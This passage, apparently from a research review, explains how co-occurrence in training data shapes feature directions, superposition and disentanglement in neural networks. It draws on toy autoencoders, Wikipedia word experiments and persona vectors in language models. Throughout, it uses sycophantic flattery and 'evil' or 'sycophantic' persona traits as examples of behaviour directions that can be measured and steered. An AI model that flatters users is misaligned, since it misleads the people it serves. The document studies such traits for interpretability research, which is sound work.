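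The same pattern appeared in a larger network that represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so most of the overlap was between features from different sets. If language models stored behaviours in this way, agreement and flattery would interfere less with each other than with behaviours that rarely accompany them.

When features were active more often, correlated pairs began to merge. The network kept one direction for the sum of the two features, (a + b)/√2, and dropped their difference, (a − b)/√2. When a pair is active, the average square of the sum is 7/12 and that of the difference is 1/12, so dropping the sum would cause seven times as much squared error. No pair merged when features were active less than about 5 per cent of the time, but all three pairs merged above about 25 per cent. For two behaviours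 with directions s + u and s + v, a complete merger would leave only the shared component, s.

### When overlap helps

Related features in real language models often form clusters instead of spreading out, which the account of interference as noise does not explain. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. Interference is incidental when a network packs unrelated features together to save space, and structural when features share a subspace because they are related, like the days of the week.

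*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives a reason why training would produce structural interference. When features are correlated, interference can supply part of the correct reading. Suppose that each passage in a small collection contains "Christmas" and "holiday", or "beach" and "holiday", or none of these words. The three features vary in only two independent ways, so two dimensions can hold them. The best linear arrangement gives each word a direction of squared length 2/3. The direction for "holiday" has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the other two, which have a cosine of −0.5 with each other. The table shows the readings without a bias or ReLU.

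| Words in the passage | Reading for "Christmas" | Reading for "holiday" | Reading for "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas, holiday | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 |
| beach, holiday | −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 |
| Christmas alone | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The network reconstructs every passage in the collection perfectly. "Christmas" supplies only two thirds of its own reading, and "holiday" supplies the rest. The researchers call this constructive interference. Spreading the words out does worse here. With three directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other, a passage with "Christmas" and "holiday" gives each of those words a reading of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

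The last row shows that when "Christmas" occurs without "holiday", the network detects "Christmas" too weakly and also detects some "holiday" that is not there.

The same calculation works for any number of features that vary in only m independent ways. The best linear autoencoder then reconstructs them perfectly, because the interference on feature i equals (1 − |w_i|²) f_i, the amount missing from the signal. Real text fits this condition only approximately. The remaining variation causes errors, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of them. A network can therefore use constructive interference and filtering together.

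Weight decay and a tight bottleneck both favour the constructive arrangement. Weight decay is a common training method that penalises the sum of the squares of a network's weights. To filter out interference and still read each feature at full strength, a network needs directions of length close to one, so their squared lengths add up to about d. In the constructive arrangement, they add up to m. These totals are 3 and 2 in the example, and about 10,000 and 200 for 10,000 words in 200 dimensions. A tight bottleneck, where m is much smaller than d, widens this gap and leaves less room to separate the features.

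*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this one. In a toy model, weak weight decay gives strong superposition, while strong weight decay leaves only about as many represented features as dimensions. However, the paper counts a feature as represented only if its vector is longer than one half, which means a squared length above 0.25. In a constructive arrangement of 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the average squared length is 0.02, so most words would fail this test even if co-occurring words made them easy to recover. Weight decay can therefore reduce the number of long vectors and still increase the overlap between related features.

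### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

The researchers tested this explanation on real text in an experiment called Bag-of-Words Superposition. They removed prepositions and other very common words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. They then split the text into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and turned each block into a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of these words appeared in it, regardless of order or repetition. This gave about 1.6 million examples for training and 180,000 held out for validation.

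The autoencoder had the same form as the one from 2022, including the ReLU. Each feature was a word, so the researchers knew exactly what the features were, which they would not in a language model. They could also read each feature's direction from the network's weights instead of estimating it from a contrast set. The co-occurrences came from real text, so the features had much richer correlations than artificial pairs.

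With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, including clusters for sports, proper names and verbs. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but strengthened again when the researchers added weight decay, as the theory predicts. The researchers saw the clusters in two-dimensional maps of the word directions. Such maps can distort distances, but three mapping methods gave similar results.

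A word could be in the right cluster even when the network reconstructed it badly. Words with a reconstruction R² below 0.3 still formed clusters by meaning, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The network had stored what these words shared with related words but little of what distinguished them. A behaviour's direction could likewise lie close to those of related behaviours because the model has stored hardly anything specific to it.

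In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed the circle that their co-occurrences predict, and no two were at right angles. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. "December" contributed to the reading for "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled, so a passage that listed every month did not produce a false reading for "Christmas".

The word "Beatles" is too rare to get a nearly separate dimension. Given this word alone, the network reconstructed almost nothing, and it did equally badly on the surnames of the band's members. On real passages, all these words had R² scores above 0.5. For 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better in context than alone. Related words raised the network's output for "Beatles", and when they appeared without it, the negative bias and the ReLU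 suppressed the false positive.

The figure for "Christmas" was also 81 per cent. This word is common enough to have a longer vector, but its reading was only 0.2 when it appeared alone, and the correct value was 1. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context improved every sample, partly through words such as "barometric". As in the three-word example, such words get weaker readings when they appear among words that don't usually accompany them.

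If a language model stored flattery in this way, agreement would be part of the evidence for flattery, so a steering vector for agreement could also strengthen the model's representation of flattery. That representation would be weaker when flattery came with disagreement. Both effects would follow from an arrangement that works well on typical text.

Different words depended on different mechanisms. The researchers compared what linear and non-linear decoders could recover from a network with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, which the researchers describe as being in linear superposition. Only a non-linear decoder could recover another 4,073 words, which were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,400 or so words were in neither group.

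This split does not measure how many words benefit from constructive interference, because a frequent word with a dimension almost to itself would also pass the linear test, and there were more dimensions than words in the linear group. The two mechanisms can also work together on a single word, as they do for "Beatles". Most of the recoverable words were not linearly recoverable at this threshold. As Shi and colleagues point out, a feature may be present even when a linear probe for it performs poorly.

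### Overlap fades as capacity grows

An autoencoder relies less on constructive interference when it has more dimensions. The researchers showed this with 12 artificial features whose co-occurrences followed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU to filter the interference, as in the 2022 experiments. With 12, every feature had its own direction at right angles to the others, and the weights no longer reflected the cycle.

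In the Wikipedia networks, different groups of words changed this way at different network sizes. As the number of dimensions grew, the directions for months approached right angles to one another, while those for Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Weight decay preserved the clusters over a wider range of sizes. Longer blocks of text also favoured constructive interference, because more words appeared together and fewer independent patterns accounted for most of the variation.

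Whether overlap due to a latent factor persists in a wider network depends on the training objective. It persists in word embeddings but disappears in an autoencoder, which only has to copy its input and, with enough dimensions, can copy each word without using information from the other words. Widening a network therefore may not distinguish this overlap from overlap due to crowding, which should also shrink. If the overlap between two behaviours shrank in a wider language model, co-occurrence could still have been its source.

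### How far the data fix the arrangement

If correlations in the data determine how features are arranged, networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar arrangements. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) measured this with small classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to compress it into a few dimensions and then identify the class with the most evidence.

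They compared three kinds of input. In the uncorrelated condition, the inputs were active independently. In the paired condition, each class had a partner whose inputs became active at the same time. In the global condition, the classes formed a cycle, and neighbours were often active together. For each condition and size, they trained ten networks and calculated the cosine between every two class directions in each one. They then correlated these cosines between the two networks in each of the 45 possible pairs. A correlation of 1 means that two networks have the same pattern of angles, even if one network's directions are rotated relative to the other's.

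| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In the larger networks, correlations between separate pairs do little to determine the arrangement, because they constrain only one of the many angles each class makes with the others. A pattern that connects all the classes determines most of it. As with word vectors, the angle between two features depends on more than how often they occur together. In the paired condition, partners tended to be at right angles, as in the 2022 experiments, so a high score does not mean that co-occurring classes are close.

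*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) explains that two networks can hold the same features and still score low on standard similarity measures, because each overlaps its features in a different pattern. When the training data don't determine how the features are arranged, the angle between two features may depend partly on the random starting weights. The cosine between two features in a single trained model is therefore weak evidence about the training data unless other training runs give a similar value.

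### Circles and maps without co-occurrence

Some tasks produce an ordered arrangement even when no inputs are correlated. To explain these cases, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes presence-coding features, which record whether something such as the word "cat" is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. Correlations can make presence-coding features overlap, but a network may need value-coding features to calculate its answer.

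In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions. In another, they trained a network on the relative positions of pairs of cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver, for the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. Each pair of numbers or cities occurred only once, so none co-occurred more than others. Even so, the numbers formed circles in the network's representations and the cities formed a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network can do modular addition by adding angles, using sines and cosines, and can find relative positions by subtracting coordinates.

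To check whether the networks used these quantities, the researchers edited each number's or city's vector. They either kept only the part that held the value-coding features and replaced the rest with its average, or removed that part and kept the rest.

| Accuracy | Cities | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding part | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding part | 22.4% | 3.1% |

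The value-coding part was less than 10 per cent of the dimensions, but it was enough for most of the networks' accuracy.

The circle of months and the circle of numbers therefore look alike but have different causes. To tell the causes apart, the researchers suggest comparing how the features are arranged with how they co-occur. The two match for the months, but the numbers have no co-occurrence pattern. The comparison is harder in a language model because a feature may contain both kinds of information. For example, a city's representation might encode both the city's coordinates and the fact that the text mentions it.

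Behaviours could involve value-coding too. A model might calculate how certain it is of an answer and use the result to choose between firm and hesitant wording. Firm and hesitant replies would then lie in opposite directions on this scale of certainty, even if the training text mixed the two freely.

### From small networks to language models

Causes are easier to isolate in small networks than in language models, because a researcher can change the correlations and keep everything else the same. The experiments show that co-occurrence can lead a network to represent features either with overlap or at right angles. Shi and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone. In the 2022 experiments, the sizes of correlated features varied independently, so overlap caused errors. In the Wikipedia experiments,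 words were either present or absent and had many related words, so overlap often helped. Experiments on autoencoders cannot show whether behaviours are more like the artificial pairs or the words, because that depends on the text that language models learn from.

Elhage and colleagues studied only simple ReLU networks on artificial data, and wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The Wikipedia autoencoders use real correlations, but they store features and read them back along the same directions, whereas the layers of a language model can read a feature along a different direction and so cancel an overlap. The researchers also have no complete theory of when constructive interference outweighs filtering.

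They also moved a step closer to language models by training a two-layer transformer on WikiText-103 to identify, at each position, which words had appeared so far. The transformer had 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of 16,000 words, and it also developed clusters by meaning and a circle of months, so the effect does not require an autoencoder. But the transformer was still trained to remember words, and training a model to predict the next word may favour keeping two features together, or apart, in ways that a memory task does not.

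## When training gives two factors separate directions

A shared component can explain why the directions of two behaviours overlap, but not why they differ. The second link in the argument is that they differ because some passages contain one behaviour without the other. Work on word embeddings, small networks and image models has made this idea more precise by specifying conditions on the training data and the task.

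### Attributes that add up

In many word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". Jiang and colleagues explained such analogies through next-word prediction. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives them from co-occurrence counts. Its model also treats each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, and assumes that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. In the simplest version, the model multiplies two words' co-occurrence by a number above one for each attribute they share and by a number below one for each attribute on which they differ.

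Suppose the attributes are royalty and gender, and the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5.

| Attributes two words share | Ratio to chance | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 0.81 |
| One | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −1.39 |

Each shared attribute adds 1.10 to the logarithm. If one word has attributes s and t and another has s′ and t′, each coded as 1 or −1, the logarithm is −0.29 + 0.55(s·s′ + t·t′). Apart from the constant, the matrix of these logarithms has one eigenvector for each attribute, so a word's vector is a sum of separate contributions from its attributes. In simulations with eight attributes, embeddings fitted to the logarithms completed every analogy once they had eight dimensions.

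The ratios don't add up in this way, because the first shared attribute raises the ratio by 0.5 and the second by 1.5. The matrix of ratios also has an eigenvector for the product s·t, which records whether the two attributes match. As embeddings fitted to the ratios are given more dimensions, they start to encode such products and the analogies get worse. For behaviours, a product term would be another reason for the direction of flattery to depend on whether the reply agrees.

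Real vocabularies contain only a small fraction of the possible combinations of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues therefore kept a random 15 per cent of the 4,096 words that 12 attributes can form, which removed more than 97 per cent of the matrix, and added noise to the rest. Embeddings with at least 12 dimensions still completed the analogies very well. The model leaves out words with several meanings and attributes that form hierarchies.

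### A missing combination

Random gaps do little harm, but a systematic gap can merge two attributes. If four words cover every combination of attributes s and t, each ±1, and the association between two words is s·s′ + t·t′, then each word has the vector (s, t). Changing s and changing t move a word along perpendicular axes. Both nonzero eigenvalues of the association matrix are 4.

If we remove the word (−1, −1), the leading eigenvector of the remaining matrix is s − t, with eigenvalue 4, and the next is s + t, with eigenvalue 2.

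| Word (s, t) | s − t | s + t |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 |

A network with two dimensions can store both columns, and the steps for s and t are still perpendicular. A difference in means over these three words would give a cosine of −0.8 between the two estimated directions, but only because the contrast set is confounded. A network with one available dimension stores only s − t, so raising s and raising t move a word in opposite directions along the same line.

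The mixture that survives depends on which combination is missing. Let s stand for agreement and t for flattery, and suppose that nobody in the training text flatters without agreeing. The sum s + t now has eigenvalue 4 and the difference s − t has eigenvalue 2, so a network with one spare dimension keeps only the sum and gives both behaviours the same direction. A network might also store the sum at full strength and the difference at a fraction k of that strength. The cosine between the two behaviour directions is then (1 − k²)/(1 + k²), which is 0 for k = 1, 0.6 for k = 0.5 and 1 for k = 0.

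This also explains why random gaps matter little. Removing one of the four words leaves the average of s·t at −1/3, but among about 600 randomly chosen words, the average for any two attributes is typically about 0.04 from zero, which is too small to tilt the axes much.

### Which combinations occur

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly when a linear autoencoder should represent factors modularly, with each neuron responding to at most one factor. The autoencoder must reconstruct every factor perfectly, have no negative activity, and minimise the sum of its squared activity and squared weights. In ordinary networks, ReLU similarly prevents negative activity, and weight decay penalises large weights.

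The penalty on weights favours perpendicular directions regardless of the data. If two directions of length one have cosine c, reading out each factor without interference requires a vector of squared length 1/(1 − c²), which is smallest, at 1, when the directions are perpendicular. In the earlier example the cosine was 0.6, so the probes had length 1.25.

The penalty on activity does depend on the data. Suppose that 20 per cent of replies agree, 5 per cent flatter, and every flattering reply also agrees. Two separate neurons, each with activity 1 when its behaviour is present and 0 otherwise, have a total average squared activity of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A mixed neuron that computes agreement minus flattery is active only for the 15 per cent of replies that agree without flattering, so its average squared activity is 0.15. A single mixed neuron isn't enough to recover both behaviours, but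 the best network includes some mixed neurons because they reduce the total activity.

If even one reply flatters without agreeing, the mixed neuron's activity for that reply would be −1. The network must add 1 to the neuron's activity on every reply to keep it from going negative. This raises the average to about 1.45, so separate neurons now require less activity.

For two factors, the representation is modular exactly when every mixture of them, with weights w₁ and w₂, satisfies

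(min[w₁a + w₂b])² + 2w₁w₂ · avg(ab) > (w₁ · min a)² + (w₂ · min b)².

Here a and b are the factors after subtracting their averages, with signs chosen so that each one's lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. In the example without solo flattery, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 give −0.06 on the left and 0.04 on the right, so the condition fails. If the data include every combination of the factors' extreme values, the condition holds however strongly the factors are correlated.

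Experiments with more complex networks followed the same pattern. In one, a network with a ReLU was trained to output which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. Removing extreme combinations from the training data mixed the two factors much more than adding an equally strong correlation while keeping every combination. Another network tracked an animal's position and its distance from a reward. As the share of rooms with fixed rather than random reward locations rose, the representation stayed modular until every room had a fixed location.

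A network may mix two factors if one combination of them is rare in training. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on four combinations, one of which made up only 1 per cent of the data. With a high penalty on reconstruction errors, the network separated the factors, but with a lower penalty it ignored the rare combination and mixed the factors. A language model, which tolerates many small errors, may do the same.

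The result about single neurons also carries over to language models less easily than the result about weights, because activations in a language model can be negative and a behaviour direction usually spans many neurons. In the pixel experiment, the network did not separate the two factors without the constraints on activity and weights.

### Separation through many tasks

A network may also need separate directions because its tasks use the factors in different ways. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, gave networks a series of noisy observations of a hidden point in a plane. A fixed random network first scrambled each observation. The trained network then had to decide which side of each of several lines the point lay on, answering for all the lines at once. It never received the point's two coordinates.

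The coordinates can be recovered from the best possible answers. With noisy observations, the probability of a "yes" depends on how far the estimated point is from the line. After 20 observations with a noise level of 0.2, for example, a probability of 84 per cent corresponds to a distance of about 0.045. Distances from enough lines determine the point's position. Vafidis and colleagues prove that an optimal network must encode this position if there are at least as many questions as coordinates and the lines point in enough different directions. The proof requires noise because without it every probability would be 0 or 1 and carry no information about distance. With many randomly chosen lines, the directions that encode the coordinates also approach right angles to each other.

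A linear decoder fitted to points from three quarters of the plane predicted coordinates in the remaining quarter with a median R² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a decoder fitted to all four quarters. In recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, the angle between the coordinates' directions approached 90 degrees only when there were many more questions than coordinates. In a small transformer, it approached 90 degrees even when there were only as many questions as coordinates.

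With 24 questions, the decoder still worked well when the coordinates had a correlation of 0.97 during training, but its performance dropped sharply at a correlation of 1. Asking the questions one at a time hurt decoding more than correlating the coordinates did. A network that was cued to answer one of two questions developed a separate representation for each question, and a linear decoder could no longer recover the coordinates.

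The formula behind the proof also implies that tasks can make two factors' directions overlap by using the factors in the same way, even if the factors don't co-occur. Suppose a network answers one question about each of two coordinates alone and two questions about their sum. In the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities, the cosine between the two coordinates' directions is 0.5, even if the coordinates vary independently. If most predictions depend on how deferential a speaker is, and few depend on whether the deference takes the form of agreement or praise, the directions for agreement and praise should overlap for this reason too.

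*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers to predict the next token of artificial sequences with several hidden factors. A model could track the probability of every combination of factors, or track each factor separately in its own perpendicular subspace. For ten yes-or-no factors, the first method takes 1,023 numbers and the second takes ten. When the factors were independent given the sequence so far, separate tracking lost no information, and the transformers learned it. Early in training, they also favoured it when dependencies between the factors made it less accurate. A language model might likewise begin with separate representations of two behaviours and learn the link between them later.

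Once separate directions exist, they can be found from few combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that if an image model represents each concept as an additive vector, two combinations for each value of a concept are enough to predict all the others. For ten shapes and ten colours, that is 20 combinations out of 100. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model can generalise to unseen combinations only if it represents concepts this way.

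### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Disentanglement is the attempt to learn a separate component for each underlying factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that raw data alone is not enough to do this. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix all of them into new variables with the same distribution. For example, if x and y are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, so do (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Either pair could have generated the same data, so no method can tell from the data alone which pair is the true one.

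They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. Random starting weights and training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the journal version, adds that different measures of disentanglement did not always agree.

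The theorem still allows the factors to be separated when the model and the data have suitable structure, and later work identified some cases. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that unlabelled data can reveal independent factors under certain assumptions about how they combine to produce the data. Ahuja (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, shows that training on labels can largely separate the factors even when there are far fewer labels than factors.

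The theorem mainly limits attempts to discover behaviours without labels. It is less of a problem for finding behaviour directions with a difference in means, which starts from labelled examples. In the example with x and y, the mixing only rotates the axes, so the directions of x and y remain perpendicular and a linear probe can recover both. The theorem also covers mixings that bend the space, which would be a greater problem.

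### Correlated factors

The 2018 theorem concerned independent factors, and most test data had been designed to make the factors independent. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 models on images in which two factors were correlated. Most were autoencoders that treat their stored variables as independent and can generate new images by drawing a random value for each. Träuble and colleagues also proved that such a model can match correlated data perfectly only by mixing the factors. If it stored height in one variable and foot length in another, it would generate too many tall people with small feet.

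When models were trained on images of simple objects whose size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle, they typically used one variable for how the two factors varied together (corresponding to s + t) and another for deviations from that pattern (s − t). The table gives the average entanglement score for the correlated pair. A higher score means the factors are harder to separate.

| Images | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Typical uncorrelated pair |
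|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement rose with correlation in all three sets, but the rise was large in only one. The mixing was also easy to undo. A linear correction using 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 reduced it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often separated the factors completely, even though the factors were still correlated across the pairs. A model with mixed variables could even reconstruct combinations that never appeared in its training data, and the two factors still varied along different lines in its space.

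Later papers relaxed the requirement of statistical independence. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with labels for every factor, a network cannot store correlated factors in statistically independent subspaces. It proposes requiring independence only among examples with the same value of a factor. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that every combination of values be possible, however rare, and Dorrell and colleagues later endorsed this criterion. None of these results rules out perpendicular directions for correlated factors, because the amounts along two perpendicular directions can still be correlated.

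### Behaviours that rarely, often or always occur together

Suppose two behaviours, coded as s and t as before, each appear in half of all replies. The table shows how much the replies vary, measured by the average square, along the sum, (s + t)/√2, and the difference, (s − t)/√2.

| Replies with both behaviours or neither | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.02 |
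| 100% | 2 | 0 |

If the behaviours always appear together, the difference is zero and their directions should coincide, even if people consider the behaviours distinct.

If two factors often appear together, whether they get separate directions depends on the cases where one appears without the other. When they appear together 99 per cent of the time, a network that ignores the difference between them uses one fewer dimension, and its average squared error is only 0.02. The directions should therefore overlap heavily in a small model, or in one that has not trained for long. They should separate in a model with enough capacity if the exceptions help it predict what comes next. In the experiments with many tasks, a correlation of 0.97 still left enough information to separate the factors.

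Two rare behaviours should have nearly perpendicular directions, even if they never appear together. If each appears in 1 per cent of replies, they would appear together by chance in only one reply in 10,000, so never appearing together would give them a correlation of only about −0.01. Opposite directions should arise when common behaviours exclude each other, as agreement and disagreement do.

The balance between the two kinds of exception matters as well as their total number. Training text probably contains plenty of agreement without flattery, but much less flattery with disagreement. If Dorrell and colleagues are right, adding passages that combine flattery with disagreement should separate the two directions more than adding the same number that combine agreement with no flattery. If both additions had the same effect, the shortage of flattery with disagreement would not explain why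 the directions overlap.

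## Behaviour directions observed in trained language models

Retraining a large language model on different text is expensive, so most evidence about behaviours comes from existing models. Researchers compute behaviour directions in the finished model or in checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. They can then see when the directions appear, how much they overlap, and whether the timing or overlap depends on the content of the training text.

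### Persona directions form early

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The developers of this open model published checkpoints from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Because a model at this stage has not learned to follow instructions, the researchers described a character, such as someone named Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a passage about what the character would do in a given situation. A second language model scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept the continuations that passed both tests and took the difference in means between those with the trait and those with its opposite.

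Directions extracted after 0.22 per cent of pretraining could already steer the model. They may form even earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent text. The timing varied by trait. The effect of the evil direction levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous direction barely worked by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that common and simple traits appear first, but they leave which data produce the directions to later work. Their suggestion would fit the results for simpler models, which learn stronger patterns earlier.

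The earliest directions had a cosine of about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining. This is far higher than random directions would have, but only 9 per cent of an early direction's squared length lay along the final one. The cosine then rose steadily. Some of this change may come from the examples, because each checkpoint generated its own continuations and their content shifted. For instance, sadism became more common among the evil continuations early in training. The evil and impolite directions also followed parallel paths on a two-dimensional map of the directions, which may mean that they share a component.

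Directions from pretraining also steered the finished chat model, which had been further trained on example conversations, preferences between replies, and tasks with checkable answers. In Apertus-8B, a model with different training data, the directions were present at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. The mathematics of the co-occurrence argument applies to models that predict existing text. If chat models inherit their behaviour directions from pretraining, the statistics of that text remain relevant to them, even though later training changes how strongly each trait shows.

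### Facts that occur together often

Facts are easier to count than behaviours. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of factual relation, such as the instrument a musician plays. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model turns its activation for the subject, Miles Davis, into a final activation from which it predicts the object, "trumpet". This takes many non-linear steps, but for some relations a single linear formula approximates all of them:

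o ≈ W·s + b,

where s is the subject's activation in a middle layer, o is the final activation, and the matrix W and vector b are the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They then used the formula to edit a subject's activation, for example to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The share of edits that worked gives the relation's causality score.

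They also counted how often about 10,000 subjects and objects appeared in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. Across relations, the causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. The average score exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, which have published checkpoints, this held both early and late in training. Some relations became linear with fewer co-occurrences.

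The relationship is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could estimate how often a term appeared in the training data from how linear its relations were, even for a model trained on different data.

These results support only part of the argument about behaviours, because they concern whether a relation has a linear form, not whether two things that co-occur have overlapping directions. The counts are raw totals, so they do not distinguish pairs that co-occur more often than chance predicts from pairs of common words. Models also recall frequent facts more accurately, so a relation may become linear because the model has learned it well rather than because of co-occurrence itself. Merullo and colleagues left out looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men, because these are much harder to count.

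### Co-occurrence explains less later in training

Co-occurrence counts may matter most at the start of training. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small transformers on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the models had to learn that the "book" a child picks up and the "book" a child talks about go together. Wu and colleagues measured how much easier a spoken word was to predict when the notes contained its matching token rather than another noun.

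For 100 nouns, Wu and colleagues counted how many 512-token stretches of training text contained both versions of the word. They then calculated how much of the variation in the nouns' benefit from their partners could be explained by the logarithm of this count. In transformers, the share explained rose sharply at first and then fell, while the average benefit kept growing. In an LSTM, an older kind of network that compresses everything it has read into a running summary, the share kept rising but the benefit stayed small. When the researchers replaced the notes with images, transformers again showed an early peak followed by a decline.

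Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence cannot fully account for what transformers learn. This agrees with the earlier finding that corpus averages describe Pythia's use of context well only at the start of training. But co-occurrence may still have been necessary even as it explained less of the variation. Once every noun has appeared with its partner often enough, further differences in the counts may no longer matter, as they seem to matter little above the thresholds in Merullo and colleagues' data.

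The mechanism challenges the idea of a shared component more directly. In a 12-layer transformer, the benefit depended on a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. These heads carried information from the word in the notes to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. Late in training, switching off about seven of them raised the model's surprisal (which is higher when the model gives the correct word a lower probability) from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. Co-occurrence can therefore link two patterns through attention, whether or not their directions overlap. The experiment did not measure angles, so it does not show whether the two versions of a word also came to share a component.

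### Angles between personality traits

Studies of personality provide some of the most complete measurements of angles between behaviours. Many use the Big Five, a standard psychological model that describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety). In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each trait in four chat models, using 200 pairs of high-trait and low-trait examples. They then averaged the cosines between these directions over a range of layers.

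They describe the traits as weakly correlated on average, with a mean cosine of about 0.09 in Llama and 0.08 in Gemma. However, positive and negative cosines largely cancel in these means. The third column below gives the mean absolute value of the ten cosines.

| Model | Mean cosine | Mean size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 | 0.30 | −0.39 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.08 | 0.24 | −0.47 | 0.44 |
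| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.15 | 0.47 | −0.51 | 0.63 |

The mean also depends on which end of each trait researchers treat as positive. Most of the negative cosines involve neuroticism. If the neuroticism direction pointed towards calm instead of anxiety, its cosines with the other traits would change sign and the mean for Llama would rise from 0.09 to 0.30. The traits are therefore distinguishable but not close to perpendicular, as partial entanglement predicts.

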